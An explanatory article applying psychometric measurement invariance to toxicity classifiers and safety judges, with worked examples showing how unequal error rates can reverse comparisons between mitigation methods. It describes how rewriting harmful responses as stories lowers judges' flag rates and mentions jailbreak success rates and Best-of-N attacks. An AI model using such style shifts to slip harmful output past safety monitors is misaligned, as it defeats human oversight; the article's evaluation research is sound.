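# Do toxicity classifiers measure the same construct across mitigation methods?

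## What do toxicity classifiers score, and what do mitigation methods change?

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores or labels a piece of text by how likely it is to be toxic, meaning roughly rude, hateful or abusive. Websites adopted these classifiers to moderate readers' comments, and researchers now also run them on the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge collections of text, a fair amount of which is unpleasant.

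Developers have many ways of making a language model less toxic, known as mitigation methods. To find out which works best, they generate several thousand texts with each version of the model, score them all with one classifier, and prefer the version with the lowest scores. This comparison is fair only if a given score means the same thing whichever version wrote the text. It may not, because mitigation methods change a model's response style (its tone, its length, how often it apologises) as well as what the response conveys, and the classifier's only input is the text. In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, toxicity would count as a construct, a property that nobody observes directly and that a score is meant to reflect. The question is whether the score reflects the same construct after different mitigation methods.

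### What a toxicity score means

Much of the early research relied on a single tool, Perspective API. This free service from Google's Jigsaw unit closes on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition concerns the comment's effect on a conversation and does not cover whether the comment is false or dangerous to act on.

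Perspective gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. Its documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, so that 0.8 means eight readers in ten would. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains that a text scoring 0.7 is not more severely toxic than one scoring 0.5, because the higher score only indicates greater classifier confidence that the text is toxic. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

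In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed that content Perspective rated 90% likely to be toxic was toxic. The probability is best read as a prediction of how people like those who labelled the training data would judge the content under the same instructions.

### Three kinds of instrument

Perspective is a comment classifier. The version that researchers used in 2020 was a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes its successor, which was pretrained on web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages, then trained further on human-labelled comments from the service's live traffic. Both versions output a probability of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues point out that language-model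 output is outside Perspective's domain, because the classifier was trained on forum or discussion comments and is intended for them.

Guard models are language models that developers fine-tune (train further, on a narrower task) to apply a written harm policy to conversations with an AI assistant. Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta describe an early one in *Llama Guard* (2023). They took opening prompts from an existing dataset about harmlessness, had a Llama model write a mix of cooperating and refusing responses, and asked an in-house team of experts to label the prompts and responses under six categories of harm. They used three quarters of the 13,997 labelled prompts and responses for training. Llama Guard returns the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. The probability of that first word also serves as a numerical score.

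Later guards are trained on far more data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, with many of the labels decided by a vote among other Qwen models. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, and it also reports whether the response is a refusal. Because safety-trained models seldom produce unsafe text, the team generated unsafe responses with base models, which lack that training. Some of the difference between safe and unsafe examples may therefore come from which kind of model wrote them. This matters for comparing mitigation methods, since a guard could learn to treat a base model's style as a sign of harm. The team did pair unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form (how to make a bomb, how to make a cake) so that the guard wouldn't rely on irrelevant wording, but this precaution applies to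 prompts, not responses.

A developer can also give a rubric to a general language model that has no specialised training. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes one set-up in which the judge model receives an attack prompt and the target model's response, then returns a written reason and an integer from 1 to 10. What the judge counts as harmful depends on its general training and the rubric's wording. Some models combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that is fine-tuned for classification but takes its policy as an input each time. OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better. "Safety judge" here means any language model, general or specially trained, that labels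 or ranks responses by safety.

These classifiers measure different things. A polite, accurate recipe for a bomb falls outside Perspective's definition because it isn't rude, but any guard model should flag it. An insulting refusal to give the recipe fits Perspective's definition, but a guard model concerned only with dangerous help should not flag it. Qwen3Guard's policy counts copyright violation as a harm, while Perspective has no category even for self-harm. A policy can also make format a safety matter. Under the Llama Guard guidelines, when a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any reply without links to health resources is inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". An evaluator who considers the link a matter of style is therefore disagreeing with the policy rather than identifying a classifier error.

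### From RealToxicityPrompts to system cards

For several years the standard test was the one that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, introduced. They cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and used the first halves as prompts. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them. Write s(i, j) for the score of continuation j of prompt i. The test yields two numbers:

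- Expected maximum toxicity: take the largest of the 25 scores s(i, 1), …, s(i, 25) for each prompt, then average these maxima over all prompts.
- Probability of toxicity: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores reaches 0.5.

GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88.

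Both metrics use the worst of 25 attempts, which makes sense for rare failures but also gives the classifier 25 chances to be wrong. If the classifier flags one harmless text in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never writes anything toxic will still have a probability of toxicity of 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. The short continuations also add noise. Welbl and colleagues noticed that a hard stop after 20 tokens can cut a longer word down to "ass", which is enough to trigger a classifier.

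Developers of current models report other quantities, mostly in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. They usually report the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely and the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refuses. The second measure is needed because a model that refused everything would do well on the first. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of violating requests, compared with 97.27% for its predecessor, and lists refusals of benign requests in a separate table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the response and any actions stay within OpenAI's policies, along with measures of over-refusal and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training). A model can do well on one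 measure and less well on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

The definition of failure has changed along with the metrics. In RealToxicityPrompts, a failure is an offensive fragment of text, whereas a safe completion rate counts replies that are acceptable given the request. That rate therefore depends on a policy and on the person or system applying it.

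### How mitigation methods work

The most obvious remedy is to remove toxic text before the model learns from it. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective to score the documents in C4, a large collection of web text, then discarded those above a threshold and trained new models on the rest. A threshold of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, and 0.05 left 22%. Gehman and colleagues tried a variant that needs less compute. They continued training the finished GPT-2 on non-toxic documents, and its probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. Both studies used a classifier to select the training data and then also used Perspective to score the results.

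Such filtering removes whatever the classifier scores highly, including false positives. These classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African-American English. Consistent with this, Welbl and colleagues found that their filtered models became worse at predicting text about marginalised ethnic groups, and that their predictions worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. A model like this will tend to write less about these groups, even positively, and to use fewer identity terms and a narrower range of dialect, regardless of any drop in insults.

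Rejection at decoding time, when a trained model produces text, does not change the model itself. Welbl and colleagues had the model write a continuation, scored it with a classifier other than Perspective, and accepted it if the score was below 0.01. Otherwise the model tried again, up to four attempts in total, and if all of them failed, the system returned the one with the lowest score. On non-toxic prompts, the probability of toxicity dropped from 0.44 to 0.05. The researchers kept Perspective out of the filter so that the same classifier would not both filter and evaluate the text, but the one they used was also trained on online comments and may share some of Perspective's scoring tendencies.

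Rejecting samples changes how often existing phrasings appear but creates no new ones. This shift can be large yet barely affect the usual measure of quality, the model's average prediction loss per token (lower is better). Welbl and colleagues proved that a filter which accepts at least a fraction ε of samples can raise this loss by no more than −(ln ε)/n on a document of n tokens. A filter that accepts at least half of samples could therefore reject every mention of female actors and raise the loss on a 100-token document by no more than 0.007, compared with a loss of about 2.4 for their standard model.

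Steering methods intervene earlier, token by token. PPLM (plug-and-play language models) attaches a small discriminator, that is, a classifier that predicts toxicity from the model's internal state. At each step it nudges that state towards lower predicted toxicity while keeping the next-token probabilities close to the original ones. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, replaced the discriminator with two further language models: an "expert" that they fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" that they fine-tuned on toxic ones. If P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the base model, the expert and the anti-expert give to a token, the new probability is proportional to

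P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

where α sets the strength of the steering. With α = 2, the value in their main experiments, a word that the anti-expert finds three times as likely as the expert does has its weight cut to a ninth. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the toxic model favours "her" over "his", so the formula pushes the other way.

DExperts doesn't use a classifier during generation, but its two models were trained on human toxicity labels from a public Jigsaw competition, and Jigsaw also makes the classifier used to score their output. The method cut GPT-2 Large's probability of toxicity from 0.520 to 0.128. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a larger language model, rose from 25 to 32, and it reached 60 with GeDi, a competing steering method. The increase indicates that the steered text reads somewhat differently from the original output, but it doesn't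 identify what changed.

Today's assistants get most of their polite and safe behaviour from fine-tuning and preference training. Developers collect harmful and harmless requests and sample several replies to each. A person or a safety judge then marks the better reply, and training makes replies like it more likely. A classifier can provide this feedback, and the Qwen team obtained a safer model by using Qwen3Guard in this way. OpenAI also teaches its reasoning models the text of its safety policies directly, an approach it calls deliberative alignment.

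This family of methods changes style more than any other, because a refusal is a different kind of text from an answer. It may open with an apology, hedge, warn, or refer the user to a helpline. Much of this change is a real reduction in harm, since the model withholds harmful instructions. But the style of refusals varies among models that are about equally safe, and it changes from release to release. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra adds fewer "unnecessarily judgmental caveats" than its predecessors. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's replies were longer and more detailed than is desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, although its overall behaviour in long conversations was in line with that of an earlier model.

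### Error rates and the base rate

In this invented example, a model writes 1,000 responses. Careful readers with an agreed definition would call 100 of them toxic, and a classifier sorts the responses as follows.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the true share of toxic responses, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of toxic responses that the classifier does not flag, here 20 in 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags, here 45 in 900, or 5%. An evaluator normally sees only the bottom row and would report that 12.5% of the output is toxic. Filling in the other rows requires an independent judgement of the same texts, which is why Welbl and colleagues had people re-rate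 the output of their detoxified models.

A stricter threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central problem in designing a guard, and gives keywords as the typical source of error, because the vocabulary of weapons, fraud and self-harm also appears in journalism, legal analysis and victim support. A classifier that relies on such words will have a much higher false positive rate on a model that answers distressed users with careful paragraphs about suicide than on small talk.

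A classifier's error rates therefore depend on the text it scores. A mitigation method is meant to lower the base rate of toxic text. If it also turns open insults into veiled contempt, the false negative rate may rise. The false positive rate may rise too if the method fills harmless replies with warnings about violence. All three changes affect the share of text that is flagged, and nobody can tell from that share alone which of them occurred.

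## How far can unequal classifier errors distort a comparison?

If a classifier's error rates differ between two mitigation methods, the method with more harmful output can receive the better score.

### The observed flag rate

Let π be the base rate, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. Harmful outputs make up a share π of the total, and the classifier flags 1 − FNR of them. Harmless outputs make up the remaining 1 − π, and it flags a share FPR of those. The share of all output that it flags is therefore

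p = (1 − FNR)π + FPR(1 − π)

For the invented table above, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.125, the 12.5% that the evaluator saw.

Collecting the terms in π turns the equation into a straight line:

p = FPR + Jπ, where J = 1 − FNR − FPR

The line starts at FPR because the classifier flags that share of a system's output even when none of it is harmful. Its slope is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance, flagging harmful and harmless text equally often.

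*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation, with correct answers in place of harmful ones, to show when a measured rate is too high or too low. Applied to harm, the flag rate is too high when the true harm rate π is below FPR/(FPR + FNR) and too low when π is above it. In the invented table, this threshold is 20%. The same classifier can therefore overstate the harm from a safe model and understate the harm from a dangerous one, even if its error rates are the same for both.

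### Equal error rates shrink the gap and keep the order

Suppose a classifier has the same two error rates on the output of methods A and B. The FPR terms cancel, which leaves

p_B − p_A = J(π_B − π_A)

J cannot exceed 1, so the reported gap is never larger than the true gap, and the two have the same sign as long as J is positive. If J is 0.75, as in the invented table, a method that cuts toxic output from 20% to 10% lowers the flag rate from 20% to 12.5%. The evaluator sees a drop of 7.5 percentage points instead of 10 but still picks the right method. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the same shrinkage for language models that grade answers.

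If two judges use the same definition of harm, both beat chance, and each has equal error rates on the two systems, they should therefore agree about which system is worse, sampling error aside. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, and 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. Either the judges apply different definitions or at least one of them makes unequal errors.

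Some evaluators rely on the shrinkage without checking that the error rates are equal. *SARSteer* (2025) steers audio-language models, which accept speech as well as text, towards refusing harmful requests. Annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing which came from defended models. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe and passed only 3 of the 186 that they considered unsafe. *SARSteer* concludes that the reported attack success rates are upper bounds and that the method's improvement is, if anything, underestimated. If both error rates were the same with and without the defence, J would be about 0.85 and the true improvement would be about 18% larger than the reported one. But the published counts pool the two conditions. If most of the 43 false alarms fell on undefended responses, the improvement could be overstated, since the difference between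 two upper bounds can be wrong in either direction.

### A worked example with unequal error rates

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports suitable error rates from an experiment in which a language model rewrote responses as stories, while the human labels of harmfulness stayed the same. The HarmBench classifier, a safety judge built on a Llama 2 model, had an FNR of 0.12 and an FPR of 0.22 on the original responses. On the stories, its FNR was 0.36 and its FPR was 0.14.

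Suppose mitigation method A produces plainly written responses and method B produces stories. Each method produces 1,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful.

| | Method A (plain) | Method B (stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful and flagged | 176 | 128 |
| Harmless and flagged | 176 | 112 |
| All flagged | 352 | 240 |
| Reported rate | 35.2% | 24.0% |

Method B appears to produce about a third less harm than method A, although the two are equally harmful. Of the 112 extra flags on method A, 48 come from harmful responses that the judge catches in plain prose but misses in a story, and the other 64 are false alarms.

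The same error rates can hide a real difference. Method B's reported rate is 0.14 + 0.50π, which matches method A's 35.2% only when π is 42.4%, more than twice method A's base rate. If method B's base rate is between 20% and 42.4%, it produces more harmful output than method A but has a lower reported rate.

The error can also make an effective mitigation method appear to increase harm. Suppose a method makes the storytelling model write plainly and cuts its harmful output from 20% to 5%. The reported rate still rises, from 24.0% to 25.3%.

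These figures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of its typical size. They come from 100 responses, 50 harmful and 50 harmless, and the difference in false positive rates is 11 false alarms versus 7. Storytelling is also a deliberate change of genre, and many mitigation methods change style less.

### When the ranking reverses

To generalise, let method A be truly less harmful than method B, so that π_A < π_B. The ranking reverses when p_A > p_B. Putting the flag-rate equation into this inequality and rearranging gives the following condition, provided J_B is positive:

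π_B − π_A < [(FNR_B − FNR_A)π_A + (FPR_A − FPR_B)(1 − π_A)] / J_B

The expression in square brackets is what the measured gap would be if both methods had method A's base rate. Dividing this spurious gap by J_B gives the real difference in harm that it can conceal. In the worked example, the bracket is 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.112, and dividing by 0.50 gives 0.224. Method B's base rate can therefore exceed method A's 20% by up to 22.4 percentage points while method B still ranks as safer.

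The base rate determines which kind of error matters more, because the difference in false negative rates has weight π_A and the difference in false positive rates has weight 1 − π_A. When harmful output is rare, false positives therefore account for nearly all of the distortion. With the same error rates as before but a base rate of 1%, method A would have a reported rate of 22.7%, and method B would need a base rate of about 17% to get the same reported rate.

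Unequal classifier errors are a concern for current models, whose measured failure rates are low. For instance, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to violating requests only about 1.5 percentage points more often than its predecessor. A false positive rate 1.5 points lower on the newer model's replies would be enough to produce this gap, though nothing suggests that the gap is spurious.

Fiedler reports a reversal on real data, though for correctness rather than safety. Two judges graded answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. According to the key, Google's Gemma 3 12B was right 4.8 points more often than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges instead scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Mistral Large, the judge with the larger error, rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only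 1% of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may be defensible, because the judges saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to decide whether it was sufficient. If so, they were grading something slightly different from what the answer key records.

In Fiedler's mathematics results, the two models' true rates were within 0.3 points of each other, but both judges put Gemma about 4 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. In law, Mistral Large overestimated each model's rate by about 39 points. The two errors cancelled almost exactly, so the reported gap of 2.5 points was close to the true 2.6. An accurate gap is therefore not evidence that the underlying rates are accurate.

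*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds a similar change of order among jailbreaks scored by safety judges. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many randomly altered versions of a prompt and keeps the response most likely to be harmful, had the highest raw success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. This adjustment removes false alarms but cannot account for harmful responses the automatic judge missed, because people labelled only the responses it had flagged.

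### How a mitigation method can change the error rates

A classifier's false negative rate can differ between methods just because they produce different mixes of harmful text, even if it judges the same text identically whatever its origin. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of open insults and 50% of veiled ones. If 90% of a model's toxic output is open insults and the rest is veiled ones, the false negative rate is 14%. If a mitigation method reduces the share of open insults to 30%, the rate rises to 38%.

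Filtering output with the same classifier used to evaluate it is the extreme case. In the invented table, a developer could discard all 125 flagged responses and publish the other 875, of which 20 are toxic. The true toxicity rate would fall from 10% to 2.3%, but an evaluator using the same classifier and threshold would report zero. The evaluator would also report zero if 200 of the remaining responses were toxic, because the classifier misses every toxic text that passes the filter. Its false negative rate on this output is therefore 100%. Filtering with a separate classifier, as Welbl and colleagues did, reduces this problem only to the extent that the two classifiers miss different texts.

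### Why larger samples and high accuracy do not help

When classifier errors are unequal, collecting more output, the usual guard against false differences, can make evaluators more confident of a difference that doesn't exist. In the worked example, the true gap is zero. With 100 responses per method, the 95% confidence interval for the reported gap runs from about −1 to 24 points, so a careful evaluator would withhold judgement. The interval narrows to 7 to 15 points with 1,000 responses per method, and to 10.8 to 11.6 points with 100,000.

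A larger sample brings the observed rate closer to p but does not bring p closer to π, because the equation for p does not include sample size. Lee and colleagues find that unlimited test data remove only the uncertainty from sampling. Evaluators can reduce the remaining uncertainty, about the judge's error rates, only by having people label more responses. An evaluator with separate error rates for each method could solve the equation for π, although such corrections have their own difficulties.

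High accuracy does not prevent distortion either, because missed harm lowers the flag rate and false alarms raise it, while accuracy counts both simply as errors. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge misses 10% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, but misses 24% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the second.

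A classifier can be more than 90% accurate on both styles and still produce a spurious gap between them. WildGuard, another judge that Eiras and colleagues tested, was 93% accurate on the plain responses and 91% accurate on the stories, but its FNR rose from 0.02 to 0.12 and its FPR fell from 0.12 to 0.06. If 20% of the outputs in each style were harmful, WildGuard would flag 29.2% of the plain responses and 22.4% of the stories.

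### Random error and method-dependent error

Label noise is random here if the chance of a mistake does not depend on which method wrote the text. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of toxic responses and 10% of non-toxic ones, whichever method wrote them. True toxicity rates of 10% and 20% then become reported rates of 18% and 26%. Both reported rates are too high and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the methods stay in the same order. In a small sample, two methods with similar rates may still appear in the wrong order, but scoring more output fixes this.

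Collecting more responses or rerunning the judge will not average out error that depends on the mitigation method. If a judge rates responses as safer when they contain an apology, it will tend to make the same mistake across responses from a method that often produces apologies.

A robustness test can therefore show that results withstand one kind of error without testing the other. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared 37 language models in *XL-SafetyBench*, using safety prompts specific to ten countries. Their main judge agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 sampled responses to jailbreaks. To test whether the remaining disagreement could alter their findings, they ran 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at random, at rates based on the observed disagreement. The rankings hardly changed. Their average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.933 and 0.975, where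 1 means an identical order.

The equal-error result predicts this stability, especially as success rates among the leading models ranged from 2.8% to 98.8%. Choi and colleagues say that the simulations do not rule out systematic bias. Models at opposite ends of their ranking would probably keep their order, since only very large differences in error rates could reverse it. Smaller differences could reorder models with similar success rates. GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of 47.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro one of 43.4%. If 45% of both models' responses were truly unsafe, a false positive rate 7 points higher on GPT-5.4's responses would produce a gap of about that size. A simulation could test for this by giving each model its own false positive and false negative rates, but realistic values would have to come from human labels for each model.

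## What does it mean to measure the same construct?

Schools and employers faced the problem of unequal errors long before anyone scored a language model. If an arithmetic exam consists of long word problems, pupils who are still learning the language lose marks even when their arithmetic is good, so a gap between their marks and those of native speakers may have little to do with arithmetic. Such an exam violates what psychometricians call measurement invariance, and their definition also applies to toxicity classifiers.

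### The definition

Let Y be the score that a classifier gives a response, θ the response's true level of the construct, and G the mitigation method that produced it. The scores are invariant across methods if

P(Y | θ, G) = P(Y | θ)

for every score, every level of θ and every method. In other words, if you already know how toxic a response truly is, learning which method produced it doesn't help you predict its score. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, give this equation for test items. They credit the version for yes-or-no answers to Mellenbergh's work of 1989 and the general version to William Meredith's of 1993.

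When the construct has only two levels, harmful and harmless, and the classifier either flags or passes each response, the equation means that the classifier's false negative and false positive rates are the same for every method. Under this equal-error condition, a reported gap is smaller than the true gap but has the same direction.

A classifier can be invariant without being accurate. A program that assigned scores at random would satisfy the equation, because its scores would depend on neither θ nor G. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that the scores follow toxicity and that they do so in the same way for each method.

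Using one classifier for both methods does not guarantee invariance either. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that repeating a procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. For example, running the same benchmark on two versions of a system can give an invalid comparison if the developer trained the newer version on the benchmark's questions. And an evaluator who studies toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures for English and French, although both must apply one definition of toxic speech.

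### Impact, DIF and bias

Suppose method B's responses get lower toxicity scores than method A's. If B's responses really are less toxic, psychometricians call the difference impact, which is what the evaluator hopes to detect. If the classifier gives B's responses lower scores than equally toxic responses from A, the difference is differential item functioning, or DIF. An item in an exam is a single question, but here it can be one classifier, one of several scores that a classifier returns, or one question in a judge's rubric.

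DIF and impact can occur together. In the earlier worked example, plain responses and stories were equally harmful, so the whole gap of 11.2 percentage points in the reported rates was DIF. If 10% of the stories had been harmful instead of 20%, the gap would have been 16.2 points, of which 5 would have been impact.

Borsboom and colleagues use "DIF" and "item bias" as synonyms, but many test developers reserve "bias" for DIF whose cause is irrelevant to the construct. The narrower usage is helpful here because it separates the statistical question of whether DIF exists from the question of whether it is a fault, which depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

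*Different Kinds of DIF* illustrates the difference with an imaginary questionnaire. A psychologist without a ruler measures height by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I would do well on a basketball team." A fairly tall woman agrees because she compares herself with other women, while a man of the same height disagrees because he compares himself with other men. The item shows DIF if the construct is height, but none if the construct is height relative to one's own sex. Borsboom and colleagues argue against discarding the item, since with a suitable analysis it still provides information about height. Human raters of model output could make a similar comparison. If they read all of one method's responses in a block, a mild insult may seem worse among polite replies than among abusive ones.

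Some language models show DIF when they classify hate speech, although the groups compared are the people a sentence attacks, not mitigation methods. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) compared versions of 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors. The versions of each template differed only in which of seven groups they named. All four models tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful texts) above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

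Wang and Song also asked the models to explain their labels. In 30 templates, Hy4 did not label the version about women hateful. For 22 of these, it explained that the sentence expressed personal dislike or did not target a group. Yet it had labeled the version about at least one other group hateful and cited protected status as the reason. This suggests that Hy4 applied a different criterion to women, not just a stricter threshold. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model's explanation need not describe the process that produced its label.

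Some groups seemed to have many more false positives than others, but most of these differences vanished when Wang and Song compared identical templates. Those differences came from reclaimed slurs, which the test suite includes for only some groups.

### The factor model and four levels of invariance

A single score per response can't separate θ from the effect of the method, so psychometricians usually combine several items that are meant to measure one construct. Besides its main toxicity score, Perspective API returns scores for insult, profanity, threat and identity attack, which could serve as items. So could the scores of several classifiers. The linear factor model describes the score on item j under method g as

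Y_jg = ν_jg + λ_jg θ + ε_jg

The intercept ν is the expected score when θ is zero, the loading λ is the rise in the score for each unit of θ, and ε is the remaining error. Averaging over a method's responses removes the error term. If A and B have the same loading, the gap between their average scores on an item is

(ν_A − ν_B) + λ(α_A − α_B)

where α is a method's average toxicity. The second term is impact. The first is DIF, and it would remain even if the two methods were equally toxic.

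*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes four levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before. The last column applies them to toxicity.

| Level | What is equal across methods | What an evaluator may compare | Meaning for a toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which construct | Nothing yet | The insult and threat scores are signs of the same underlying toxicity in both outputs |
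| Metric | Also the loadings | Unstandardised associations, such as regression slopes | A given increase in toxicity raises the score equally for both methods |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also the average level of the construct | Equally toxic responses receive the same score on average |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The same as at the scalar level | The scores are equally noisy for both methods |

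Configural invariance would fail if the threat score reflected hostility before safety training but warnings about violence afterward. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that when configural invariance fails, researchers cannot compare scores between groups at all, because either the constructs or the items that measure them differ.

If metric invariance holds but scalar invariance does not, an evaluator can still compare how much a more toxic prompt affects the response under each method, but can't tell which method is more toxic. For example, if a classifier took 0.04 off the score of every response from an apologetic method, that method's average score would fall but the slope relating prompt toxicity to response score would not change.

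According to Leitgöb and colleagues, most applied studies skip strict invariance because it has no direct consequences for comparing averages of the construct. But toxicity evaluators often report the share of responses that score above a threshold, and noise affects that share. Suppose two methods produce equally mild responses, with scores normally distributed around an average of 0.3. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for one method, about 2% of its responses score above 0.5. If noise raises the standard deviation to 0.2 for the other, about 16% do, and that method appears seven times as toxic. Noise has an even greater effect on metrics based on the worst of 25 attempts.

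Full invariance is rare in survey research. Some researchers settle for partial invariance, in which as few as two items have equal loadings and intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues report that simulation studies have produced conflicting results on whether two are enough. With toxicity classifiers, an evaluator may struggle to find even two trustworthy items, because classifiers trained on similar comments may respond to a new style in the same way. If an apology lowers every item's score in proportion to its loading, the factor model attributes the whole drop to θ. The items then appear invariant, and the apologetic method appears less toxic.

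### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF can be the same at every level of toxicity or vary with it. Mellenbergh (1982), in *Contingency Table Models for Assessing Item Bias*, called the first kind uniform and the second non-uniform. In a model for flags, responses fall into bands of toxicity i, and the log-odds of a flag (the logarithm of the chance of a flag divided by the chance of a pass) are

C + S_i + G_j

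Here C is a constant, S_i is the effect of toxicity band i, and G_j is the effect of method j. Without DIF, the G_j term is unnecessary. With uniform DIF, the method shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every band. Non-uniform DIF requires another term, SG_ij, for each combination of band and method.

In the factor model, different intercepts produce uniform DIF and different loadings produce non-uniform DIF. For example, if toxicity θ runs from 0 to 10, a classifier's average score might be 0.05 + 0.08θ for method A and 0.15 + 0.04θ for method B. The classifier then overrates B's responses relative to A's when toxicity is below 2.5 and underrates them when it is above 2.5. At a toxicity of 8, A's responses average 0.69 and B's average 0.47. This could happen if B added warnings with alarming words to harmless replies and turned open insults into sarcasm.

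Adding the same amount to each of B's scores would fix uniform DIF but not this kind. If an evaluator chose that amount by checking only mild responses, it would shift the scores of severe ones in the wrong direction.

In the experiment behind the earlier worked example, rewriting responses as stories lowered the HarmBench classifier's log-odds of flagging them by about 1.4 for harmful responses and 0.5 for harmless ones. The sample is so small that chance could easily explain the difference between the two drops, so the effect may still be uniform.

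### The same measurement can support different predictions

A moderator who sees a flagged text wants to know how likely it is to be toxic. The definition uses the reverse probability, the chance of a flag given the text's toxicity. Psychometricians call a test predictively invariant when the same score predicts the same outcome in every group, for example when job applicants with equal scores do equally well in the job whatever their background. For a toxicity classifier, the outcome could be the judgment of careful human readers.

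The classifier in the invented table misses 20% of toxic responses and flags 5% of harmless ones. Suppose these rates hold for both methods, but 10% of method A's responses are toxic and only 2% of method B's are. Out of 1,000 responses from A, the classifier flags 80 toxic and 45 harmless ones, so a flag is right 64% of the time. Out of 1,000 from B, it flags 16 toxic and 49 harmless ones, so a flag is right 25% of the time. The classifier is measurement invariant, but a moderator who sees a flag can be less confident that the response is toxic if it came from B.

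In the 1990s the psychometrician Roger Millsap showed that this conflict is general. When groups differ in their average level of the construct, a test that has one kind of invariance will usually lack the other. If flags on B's output were right 64% of the time, with the same false negative rate, the classifier would raise only 9 false alarms instead of 49. Its false positive rate would then be 0.9% for B and 5% for A, which violates measurement invariance.

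Evaluators often validate a classifier by having people review the flagged responses and calculating the share they confirm. If that share differs between mitigation methods, the classifier may still measure toxicity the same way for both. If the share is equal even though one method's responses are much less toxic, the classifier may be measuring toxicity differently for each.

For the same reason, a score that matches the probability of toxicity in one collection may not match it in another. Suppose a score of 0.8 is four times as common among toxic texts as among harmless ones. In a collection where half the texts are toxic, 80% of the texts with this score are toxic, so the score matches the probability. If a mitigation method reduces the toxic share to a tenth and the classifier remains invariant, only 31% of the texts with this score are toxic.

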